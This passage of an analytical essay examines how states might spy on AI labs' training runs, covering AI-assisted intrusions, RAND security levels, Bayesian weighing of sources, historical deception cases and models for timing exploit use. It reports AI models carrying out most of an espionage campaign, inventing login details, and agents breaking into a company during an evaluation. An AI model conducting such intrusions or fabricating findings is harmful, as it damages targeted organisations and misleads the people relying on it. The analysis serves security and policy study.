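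CNN could not verify where the data came from, although several experts who looked at samples thought it was genuine. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* notes that other researchers were sceptical. The volume is a reason for doubt, because copying 10 petabytes in six months means sending about 5 gigabits per second nonstop. A national centre may well have a connection that fast, but somebody there should have noticed the traffic. The samples may be real and the total exaggerated.

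FlamingChina described research in fields such as aerospace, bioinformatics and nuclear fusion, but did not advertise an AI training schedule. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that many of the governments that would want such data may already have it. This guess is plausible because an intelligence service that had been reading the centre's files would have no reason to advertise them.

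### How AI is changing the cost

Until recently the main cost of an intrusion was skilled labour. The US Department of Justice alleges in an indictment that i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, worked with at least 43 state security and police bureaus and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus extra for analysing the contents. Sometimes i-Soon allegedly broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards, so a government might be offered a lab's files that it had never asked for.

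In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The company detected the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts over the following ten days.

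If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Some security researchers doubted how independent the AI had been, partly because Anthropic published few technical details that others could check. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. If the goal is to learn when a training run starts, a false date reported with confidence could be worse than a failed intrusion.

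The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has produced more controlled evidence by building a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about two working days. In results published in March 2026, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on a fixed budget, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

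A rough calculation shows what this could do to prices:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attempt in these tests could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $500 at an assumed average of $5 per million. At three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost about $1,700, a sixth of i-Soon's lowest price. But i-Soon's customers were paying for real mailboxes, and the price had to cover the company's profit and its failures.

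The simulation was also easier to attack than a well-run lab because it had no defenders and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A spy who wants to follow a ten-week training run has to stay unnoticed throughout, and the institute's results do not measure whether a model could do this.

Real intrusions are beginning to involve AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate campaign in which a China-linked hacker stole thousands of documents over several months. Researchers suspect the hacker used language models to write custom tools. AI also helps defenders. According to 日本時事新聞, RIKEN used AI to search its logs again after its first report and found the traces of access to users'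 addresses and affiliations within four days.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of how well a lab could resist such attacks comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Largest operation of this kind |
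|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

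Cheaper intrusions make each security level harder to maintain. If AI cut the cost of an operation to a tenth, an attacker with $1 million could attempt what RAND budgeted at $10 million, and a lab at SL3 would face some attacks that now require SL4 defenses. Expertise and access also limit attackers, and RAND assumes that the strongest states have built these up over decades.

Outsiders can only estimate where the labs stand in 2026, because none appears to have published an independent audit against this scale. Anthropic has made the clearest public statement. In May 2025 it introduced protections that it said should stop criminal groups, most insiders and broad, untargeted state campaigns. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company from that claim. This sounds roughly like SL3, but it is the company's own account. Google DeepMind's safety framework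 recommended in 2025 that a lab reach SL4 by the time its models could fully automate AI research, but this doesn't describe the company's current defences.

Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that most American labs had improved their security somewhat in the previous year, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese operations. The recording case at OpenAI suggests that gaps remained in 2026, at least outside the systems that store weights.

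The higher levels take more time and money and make work less convenient. RAND's advice for SL3 includes keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. For SL5, it recommends training and research networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

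There seems to be no reliable public figure for the total cost of the extra security. If it made the earlier ninety-day run 5% slower, the run would take four and a half days longer and cost about $22 million more at two dollars per chip-hour. A similar delay to every experiment would probably do more harm, because researchers need the results of one before they can design the next. Harris and Harris think the most secure version would need a data centre designed for security from the start, with a lead time of years.

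They also quote a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger and had decided that falling behind competitors would hurt the company more than bad security would. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. If he was right, better advice won't change much unless governments or customers make weak security more expensive.

### Protecting weights and hiding a schedule

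RAND designed its security levels to protect weights, and some of the best measures for that do almost nothing to protect a training schedule, mainly because a schedule is so much smaller. If a lab limited data leaving its cluster to 10 megabits a second, copying out the full checkpoint estimated earlier for a model like V4-Pro, about 19 terabytes, would take nearly six months. Copying out a 50-kilobyte job list would take 0.04 seconds.

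Encrypting stored weights has the same limitation. The encrypted files are useless to a thief without the key, but the scheduler must still be able to read how many machines each job should get. A lab can protect its weights very well and still list the start date of its next run in a calendar that two thousand employees can open.

Complete isolation helps with both. If the scheduler is on a network with no outside connection, a remote intruder can't reach it directly. But capacity planners, finance staff and the cloud provider work outside that network and need to know some of the dates and quantities to do their jobs.

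To hide a schedule, a lab would have to protect many small records that nobody thinks of as secret. It could let each team see only its own jobs, change code names between stages so that Wren-7 didn't so obviously follow Wren-6, and keep job names out of automatic alerts and requests to suppliers. Each of these measures makes somebody's work harder. For example, an engineer who can't see the other jobs on a cluster will take longer to find out why her own is slow.

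The end of a run may be easier to hide from the cloud provider. Labs are usually short of chips, so when Heron finishes, other teams will be waiting to use its 40,000 chips. If their jobs start within the hour, the provider's records will show no change in the lab's use.

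## How would the fragments be combined, and how wrong could the answer be?

Suppose an intelligence service has the imaginary lab's scheduler table, so it knows that Heron started on 23 March on 40,000 chips. A researcher has also told it that Heron is the lab's next flagship model. But the table lists machines only by internal label, and five data centres are large enough to hold them. The service will probably ask other sources which data centre holds the machines and check whether their answers agree.

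### Two sources who agree

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how strongly agreement between reports supports an answer. It compares how likely the reports would be if the answer were right with how likely they would be if it were wrong.

Call the sites A to E, and give each the same 20% chance at the start. The service has two sources, perhaps a technician and a supplier's clerk. Each names the right site 70% of the time and each of the four wrong sites 7.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both name A, there are two possible explanations:

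- Heron is at A and both sources are right: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098
- Heron is at one of the other four sites and both wrongly name A: 4 × 0.2 × 0.075 × 0.075 = 0.0045

The probability of A is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

0.098 ÷ (0.098 + 0.0045) ≈ 96%

One source alone would have given 70%. The second adds so much because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If the clerk had only repeated what the technician told him, the answer would still be 70%.

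Now add a 20% chance that the rival controls both sources and points them at the same wrong site, chosen at random. There are now three explanations:

- The sources are free and right: 0.8 × 0.098 = 0.0784
- The sources are free and both wrong: 0.8 × 0.0045 = 0.0036
- The rival controls them, Heron is at another site (an 80% chance), and A is the wrong site that the rival picked from four: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04

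0.0784 ÷ (0.0784 + 0.0036 + 0.04) ≈ 64%

The chance of error has risen from less than one in twenty to more than one in three. The sources' agreement also raises the probability of deception from 20% to about 33%, because controlled sources always agree and free ones agree only about half the time.

More sources don't help if the rival may control them too.

| Sources who all name A | Probability of A if all are independent | Probability of A with a 20% chance that the rival controls them all |
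|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 49% |

A third source that the rival could not have reached would raise the 64% to about 94%. So the service should focus on finding a different kind of source, such as an electricity contract to compare with two people's reports.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. It assumes that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper also notes that under ancient Jewish law, a court that voted unanimously to convict in a capital case had to acquit. As more witnesses agree, confidence in the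 suspect's guilt falls back towards the 50% it started from, because a biased line-up is uninformative, whereas confidence in the Heron example keeps falling towards zero, because the rival is deliberately pointing to a false answer.

Nobody can measure the 20%, and the result depends heavily on it. A 5% chance of control would put A at 87%, and a 32% chance would put it at about 50%.

### Double agents

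Britain controlled nearly all of Germany's spies on its territory during the Second World War. One double agent, the Spaniard Juan Pujol, had persuaded the Germans that he ran a network of 27 helpers, all invented. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, he reported that the landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks. Pujol's reports seemed to draw on more than two dozen sources, but they all came from one man working for Britain.

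Cuba seems to have managed something similar in peacetime. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, told the CIA that almost all the Cubans it thought it had recruited were working for Havana.

A good record doesn't clear a source of this suspicion, because a double agent has to deliver true reports to keep the other side's trust. A lab could give away ten accurate facts about minor jobs with little harm to itself, then use the eleventh report to send a rival to the wrong site for Heron.

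### Curveball

Some sources deceive without working for anyone. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", falsely told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a panel President Bush appointed to explain the intelligence errors before the 2003 invasion, describes how American agencies came to believe him.

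Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate attributed the mobile facilities to multiple sources. It appeared to rest on four, but it depended almost entirely on Curveball. The other three had each provided only one report on the facilities, and one of them later retracted his report. The CIA had judged another to be a fabricator months before the estimate, but the Defense Department never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again.

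The Defense Department service saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether Curveball was credible. They could check only whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. Similarly, an engineer who describes a cluster in convincing detail has shown that he understands clusters, but he may never have been inside that one.

In the autumn of 2002, a German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that another officer remembered warning the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and hearing him reply, "Oh, my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the commission he did not remember such a warning. Secretary of State Colin Powell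 presented the mobile facilities to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

The Germans had refused to let the Americans question Curveball, and before the invasion the CIA could not easily check his story in Iraq. According to the journalist Bob Drogin, a CIA officer began checking it in Baghdad in September 2003, starting at the home of Curveball's former boss. A service checking an engineer's claims about a Chinese or American lab would have the same trouble, because it could not realistically ask the lab about the engineer.

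### Planted documents

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised them as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA took months to look at the papers closely, according to the WMD Commission. The CIA then concluded that three earlier reports of the sale, from a foreign intelligence service, had come from the same forgeries. Anyone who had compared the papers with the reports would have found that they matched and might have taken the match for confirmation.

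A false document about a lab could come from the lab or its government, but also from a business competitor or someone who just wanted to sell it. Spotting a careful forgery may require a person who knows how the organisation writes. In August 1995, UN inspectors showed Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, a faxed page about the country's nuclear programme that had supposedly been sent to him. According to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' record of the meeting, he called it false at once, partly because nobody would have written to him in such detail.

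### Decoy jobs and stale reports

No AI lab is publicly known to have run a decoy job. Keeping 40,000 chips busy for ten weeks with a fake training run would cost about $134 million at two dollars per chip-hour, and it would delay real work. Changing job labels would cost almost nothing. The lab could name a customer-service job "heron" and give the real run a dull name. This would fool someone who had only the scheduler table, but probably not someone who could also read the training logs, and it might confuse the lab's own engineers.

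A rival can also describe a project truthfully but lie about where it is. Iraq had admitted to the inspectors that it had worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium, but insisted that the work was done at a site called Tuwaitha. Kamel said it was done at Rashdiyah, and that Iraq had named Tuwaitha "to divert attention". The accurate technical details probably made the false location easier to believe.

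A report can also become wrong without any deception. Suppose both sources are honest, the probability of A is 96%, and the lab has a 5% chance each week of moving Heron to another site. After eight weeks, the chance that Heron was at A and has stayed there is:

0.96 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 64%

An eight-week delay therefore does about as much damage as the 20% chance of deception. The service could limit the damage from delay by dating every report and lowering its confidence in each one as it ages, but it would first need some idea of how often the lab moves its runs.

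### Hussein Kamel

Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and fled to Jordan in August 1995. On the evening of the 22nd he talked for about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors, and two of Ekeus's colleagues. He said that "all" of Iraq's biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its missiles had been destroyed, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He added that Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for missile parts and two launchers. When an inspector objected that the UN teams had found no traces of destruction, Kamel replied that Iraq had done it before the inspectors arrived.

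He was largely right. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no substantial chemical stockpile. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and probably its remaining bulk agent by 1992. But Kamel did make mistakes. He denied that Iraq had ordered a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq had already admitted giving the order and the IAEA accepted that it had. Some of his correct answers added little. He confirmed that Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents, but Ekeus had included that number in his question.

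There were good reasons to doubt him. He had helped run the programmes that Iraq concealed, and he wanted to bring down the government. His central claim was also weak evidence, because someone hiding weapons would have said the same thing. But a liar protecting Iraq would have had little reason to mention the blueprints and launchers.

Two days before the interview, Iraq had led inspectors to a farm that it said belonged to Kamel's family. They found more than a hundred trunks and boxes, whose contents included papers on past weapons programmes. The papers were real and confirmed that Iraq had hidden a great deal. American officials later used this part of the story. Democracy Now! points out that President Bush and Powell both cited Kamel when making the case against Iraq. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* notes that the public did not learn of his claim that the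 weapons had been destroyed until Newsweek published it, in an issue dated 3 March 2003.

### When analysts expect deception

American intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. In a 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and published, the CIA blamed analysts for failing to see events as a paranoid dictatorship would. Time quotes the review's observation that proven skill at deception "becomes a heavy factor" in an analyst's later judgements.

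Analysts then began to treat contrary evidence as further proof that Iraq was hiding something. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile facilities used, analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to mislead them. Iraq had also bought aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges and dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

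Under Bayes' rule, if finding a mobile facility would raise the probability that Iraq had such facilities, then failing to find one after a proper search must lower it, at least slightly. An analyst whose confidence rises whatever happens isn't learning from the evidence. The same would apply to someone who thought a rival lab was secretly training a dangerous model and took both a busy cluster and a quiet one as confirmation.

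More insiders might not have corrected the error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Only Hussein Had Full Picture* (2004), Saddam astonished his top generals shortly before the invasion by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons. Before that meeting, two honest generals could have confirmed each other's story and both been wrong. Engineers at a lab might similarly believe their run will produce the next flagship model because nobody has told them that managers have changed their minds.

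### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

Washington may have underestimated DeepSeek, the opposite of the agencies' mistake in Iraq. The release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the outgoing Biden and incoming Trump administrations, as well as investors. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* (Mok) puts Nvidia's loss of market value on 27 January at $589 billion. The Hoover Institution (2026) calls the episode a strategic shock because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

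Policymakers overlooked public signs, including Chinese media profiles of DeepSeek from 2023 and a preview of R1 that the company released in November 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as that autumn. It infers from officials' surprise that intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned anyone what the company's progress meant.

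This is plausible but unproven. Pentagon employees could have tried a chatbot out of curiosity without telling an intelligence analyst. The agencies may also have sent a warning that senior officials didn't read, or that reached only a few of them. It isn't publicly known whether any agency had a source inside DeepSeek, had assessed R1 before its release, or had told the president about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is suitably cautious in saying that R1 shocked "possibly even" the intelligence community. If the official's February 2026 claim about an unreleased DeepSeek model was based on the agencies' own evidence, it suggests that they were watching the company more closely by then.

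Officials may also have had a fairly accurate idea of the gap between the two countries. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model it most resembled. If officials had heard and believed OpenAI's estimate, R1's ability should not have shocked them, though its low reported cost might have.

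After the initial surprise, some people overestimated DeepSeek. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Fist, of the Institute for Progress, told a House subcommittee that comparisons with Sputnik were misleading because DeepSeek's best work was about level with American models from eight months earlier. He also said that Washington's first reaction had relied on DeepSeek's own account of its models because the government had no independent analysis. Fist was asking Congress for a team of technical experts to provide that analysis, and The Cipher Brief's article called for more resources for technology intelligence, so both had a reason to stress the failure.

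### Place, purpose and progress

A government that combines all its fragments can still be wrong about where a training run is, what it is for, or how far along it is. If its leader is considering an attack, these mistakes have different consequences.

A mistake about a cluster's location can kill people who have nothing to do with the training run. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. George Tenet, its director, told Congress that an officer had used an unsound method to locate the agency, and that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's current address. The embassy had moved there in 1996. The databases were consistent with one another, but they all had the same gap. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.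 A government attacking a data centre could make the same kind of mistake and leave the training run untouched.

If the attacker is wrong about what the machines are being used for, the attack hits the intended machines, but they may be serving customers or training a model that doesn't matter. An attack on Heron, the largest job in the earlier table, would have started a conflict without delaying Wren, the model that was about to be released.

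How long a leader has to act depends on how far the training run has progressed. If Wren will finish in ten days and the analysts think it is only half done, an attack may come too late, especially if the lab has copied a recent checkpoint to another site. If they think a run is almost finished when it has months to go, the leader may give up on diplomacy too soon. A rival can encourage either mistake. AI Frontiers suggests that a state might spread false information to seem less advanced and so avoid sabotage. A lab looking for investors has an incentive to seem more advanced than it is.

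The run's purpose probably matters most to the decision to attack, because attacking a harmless run is a mistake even if the rest of the report is correct. Purpose is also the hardest of the three to check, because the few people who know why a run matters may be lying or misinformed. A false report about progress makes this worse, because a leader who believes only days remain won't wait for another source.

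A leader should also ask for the chance that all three answers are right. Suppose it is 64% for place, as in the example with possible deception, 80% for purpose and 70% for progress. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.64 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 36%

Raising the figure for location to 96% would bring this only to about 54%. The errors may not be independent either, since a double agent who lied about the site could also have lied about the run's purpose and end date.

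## How long does access last, and what is lost when it is used?

The government in the last example had only a 36% chance of being right about place, purpose and progress together, so it would have good reason to wait for more reports. But its sources may stop working while it waits. If it acts on their information instead, the rival may identify them.

### Losing access without using it

Suppose that on 1 April the service can follow Heron through both an infrastructure engineer who works on the run and a hidden connection to the job scheduler. It could lose both without anyone at the lab suspecting a spy. A manager might transfer the engineer to the product team, where he can no longer open Heron's logs. A software update might close the flaw that let the service in, or an administrator might change a password. Access can also sometimes end because a person notices something odd. OpenAI's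 staff found the recorder in their conference room about two days after they believe someone put it there.

Access can also outlast the training run it was meant to track. If Heron finishes on 1 June, the engineer may still be willing to talk on 2 June and the connection may still work, but nobody needs to know which machines Heron was using. The next run may have a different team and a different cluster.

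Small risks add up, as they did with stale reports. If the scheduler connection has a 5% chance of failing each week, the chance that it still works is about 60% after Heron's ten weeks and 7% after a year.

Persistence is the usual term for the chance that a source left unused in one period will still work in the next. Stealth is the chance that a source will still work after someone has used it.

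### Losing access by using it

Reading a job list quietly may leave few traces. The risk of discovery is much greater when a government does something it could not have done without the information, because the rival will then ask how it knew.

A public accusation can end access. In May 1927 British ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules, and for years British codebreakers could not read the most important Soviet diplomatic messages.

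An arrest has the same problem, since a trial needs evidence. In the late 1940s, American codebreakers found traces of Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall in wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed, so British prosecutors never had to show the telegrams to a court. Hall did not confess, and the United States never charged him, at least partly to keep the codebreaking secret, although Moscow had almost certainly already heard about the codebreaking from its own agents.

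The official's claim about DeepSeek may have put its source at similar risk, because it named the chip, the model and the region. Suppose that in a company of 5,000 people, 300 know what the hardware is, 100 know where it is, and 40 know both and which model is training there. An accusation that includes all three facts narrows the company's suspects to those 40. A vaguer accusation would protect the source better, but fewer people would believe it.

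Sabotage and air strikes reveal even more, because the attacker has to choose a particular target on a particular day.

### A model of when to use a source

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev worked out how long the owner of such a source should wait before using it. They call the source a "resource", which can be a software flaw, an insider or both. The idea goes back to Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), which dealt with cracked codes, spies and double agents.

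In the model, the owner learns each year how much is at stake at that moment. The owner doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the resource is then:

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. P is persistence and S is stealth. The discount factor, w, reflects that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now.

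The formula comes from adding up two cases. In a year when the owner uses the resource, it yields G at once, and it keeps its future value only if it survives being used, which adds wSV. In a year when the owner waits, it yields nothing but is more likely to survive, which is worth wPV. So:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving this for V gives the formula above.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, like the roll of a die. Let w be 0.9 and S be 0.2, so the resource has only one chance in five of surviving use. With a threshold of 4, p is one half and G is 5, the average of 4, 5 and 6. If P is 0.9, then:

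V = 2.5 / (1 − 0.81 + 0.315) ≈ 4.95

The table gives the same calculation for every threshold, with high and low persistence.

| Use the resource when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

With high persistence, the owner should wait for a 4. With low persistence, the owner should act on anything better than a 1.

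Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, so the owner gives up w(P − S)V in future value. When P is 0.9, this loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or about 3.1, and using the resource is worthwhile only for stakes of 4 or more. When P is 0.5, the loss is only about 1.2, because the resource would probably have been lost soon anyway. An owner who expects to lose access soon preserves little by waiting, and so has more reason to use it early.

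A slightly wrong threshold loses little value. When persistence is high, waiting for a 3 is almost as good as waiting for a 4. But an owner with short-lived access who waits for a 6 loses more than half of the access's value.

Stealth, by contrast, makes patience less worthwhile. Suppose the owner only reads the scheduler and never acts in public, so S is 0.85 and P is 0.9. The best threshold is then 1, and the value rises to 14.9, three times the earlier value. A service that can read quietly should therefore do so all the time, and be patient only with uses that would expose the source.

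Axelrod and Iliev also considered stakes that are usually low and occasionally enormous. If the six levels are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy with high persistence is to wait for one of the top two levels, rather than the top three as before. A state that expects one AI training run to matter far more than the others would have similar reasons to save its best source.

### Does the model fit real cases?

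The paper applies the model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Its persistence was low because it relied on four unknown software flaws and would probably have stopped working if Iran had fixed any of them. Its designers made it stealthy, and it went undetected for 17 months. In the model, low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers used Stuxnet early.

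In September 2010, China halted rare-earth exports to Japan to free the captain of a fishing boat, whom Japan released within three days. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials and could probably have kept that position for years. After the halt, importing countries began investing in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important.

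These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because nobody outside the governments knew the persistence, the stealth or the stakes, and the paper mostly infers them from the events it is trying to explain. For example, it suggests that Chinese hackers constantly spy on American companies either because they expect to lose their access soon or because they expect nobody to notice. The model is consistent with both explanations, though they are nearly opposite. In the one case where the timing didn't fit, the paper concluded that China had made a mistake rather than that the model was wrong.

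### What the model leaves out

The dice model fits a single training run poorly because its stakes don't depend on what happened before, whereas a run becomes more valuable as it nears completion, and the chance to stop it disappears when it ends. According to the paper, such dependence would matter over very short periods. For Heron, a simpler rule may be more useful. If access has a 5% chance of failing each week, there is a 77% chance that it will last another five weeks. Waiting that long makes sense only if using the access then would be worth at least 1.3 times as much as using it now.

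The model also treats the defender as part of the weather. P and S are fixed numbers, though a real lab could change them. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* includes a defender who regularly rearranges the network, which resets what the attacker has learned. The attacker's chance of telling real targets from decoys after t days is:

ρ(t) = 1 − e^(−κt)

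where κ is the speed of learning. Suppose the intruder reaches 50% after ten days. If the lab never rearranged anything, the average over Heron's ten weeks would be about 80%. If it rearranged everything every ten days, the average would be 28%. The lab's engineers would also have to relearn their own network seven times.

A defender may prefer to leave a source in place. *Spies in a barrel* (2025) models a state that learns what foreign agents are doing from their earlier choices, while the agents hold back to avoid giving themselves away. A lab that finds the hidden connection to its scheduler could keep it open and feed it false entries. The source would have survived in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, but every report from it would harm the state that was spying.

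Finally, the formula doesn't account for mistaken attacks. G is the average gain from using the resource, and in the dice example it is always positive. Suppose instead that a government attacks when the stakes are 6 and has a 36% chance of being right, as in the previous section. Its expected gain is 0.36 × 6, or about 2.2, minus 0.64 times the loss from a mistaken attack. If that loss is more than 3.4 on the same scale, the attack does more harm than good on average, even at the highest stakes. Axelrod and Iliev agree that owners most need a better way to estimate the gains and losses, including political ones. They also suggest extending the model so that both sides can attack and learn.

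### How long software flaws survived before AI

To estimate persistence, an owner needs to know how long secret flaws usually last. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. In March 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND published a study of about 200 zero-days collected between 2002 and 2016, and the exploits (working methods of attack) that used them. They found that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or longer. Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones.

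Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. CyberScoop reports that they had discovered 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, which is shorter than these rates alone would suggest, presumably because ordinary upgrades also removed flaws that nobody had reported.

If the risk of loss were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean an annual persistence of about 87%. A quarter of the exploits would then fail within two years, and a quarter would last more than nine and a half. These figures are close to RAND's findings, so a constant risk seems a fair approximation. With 87% persistence and the stealth assumed earlier, the best threshold in the die game is 3, with 4 almost as good.

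In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed these numbers and said the average lifespan was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. An average of one year means a persistence of only 37%, and at that level the owner should use an exploit immediately. The RAND data may also have been unusual. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and that it shows how often flaws became public. It would therefore miss flaws that a rival intelligence service found and kept secret.

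Persistence also depends on the kind of software. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND report by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, examined 233 flaws with data up to August 2022. Flaws in phones had been usable for an average of 132 days, compared with 1,115 days for flaws in corporate IT infrastructure, such as routers and mail servers. Phone makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average. A service that depends on a lab employee's phone should expect to lose access sooner than one inside the lab's mail server. However, the infrastructure average comes from only ten flaws, and half of them lasted no more than about 510 days.

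These lifetimes are shorter than those in the 2017 study partly because Tierney and colleagues counted from the last major update before someone discovered the flaw. Some of the flaws had probably been there much longer. A government that wants lasting access has to keep paying for replacements, and the report estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years.

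### Does AI shorten their lives?

AI models can now find software flaws that people missed for decades. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* reports that the search took two days and about $20,000 of computing, and turned up several dozen other problems. According to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Mythos found 90 critical flaws in a single month in SharePoint, the Microsoft program where many companies keep internal documents. A government might have been secretly using any of these flaws to gain access.

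The broadest measurement is in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. It counts 89,749 publicly recorded flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws whose code the researchers could date, severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month from July to October as in 2025.

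If the flaws that spies hold were also disappearing six times as fast as in RAND's data, the chance of a flaw lasting another year would fall from 87% to about 42%. If they were disappearing eleven times as fast, it would fall to 20%. In either case, the best policy in the die game would be to use an exploit immediately.

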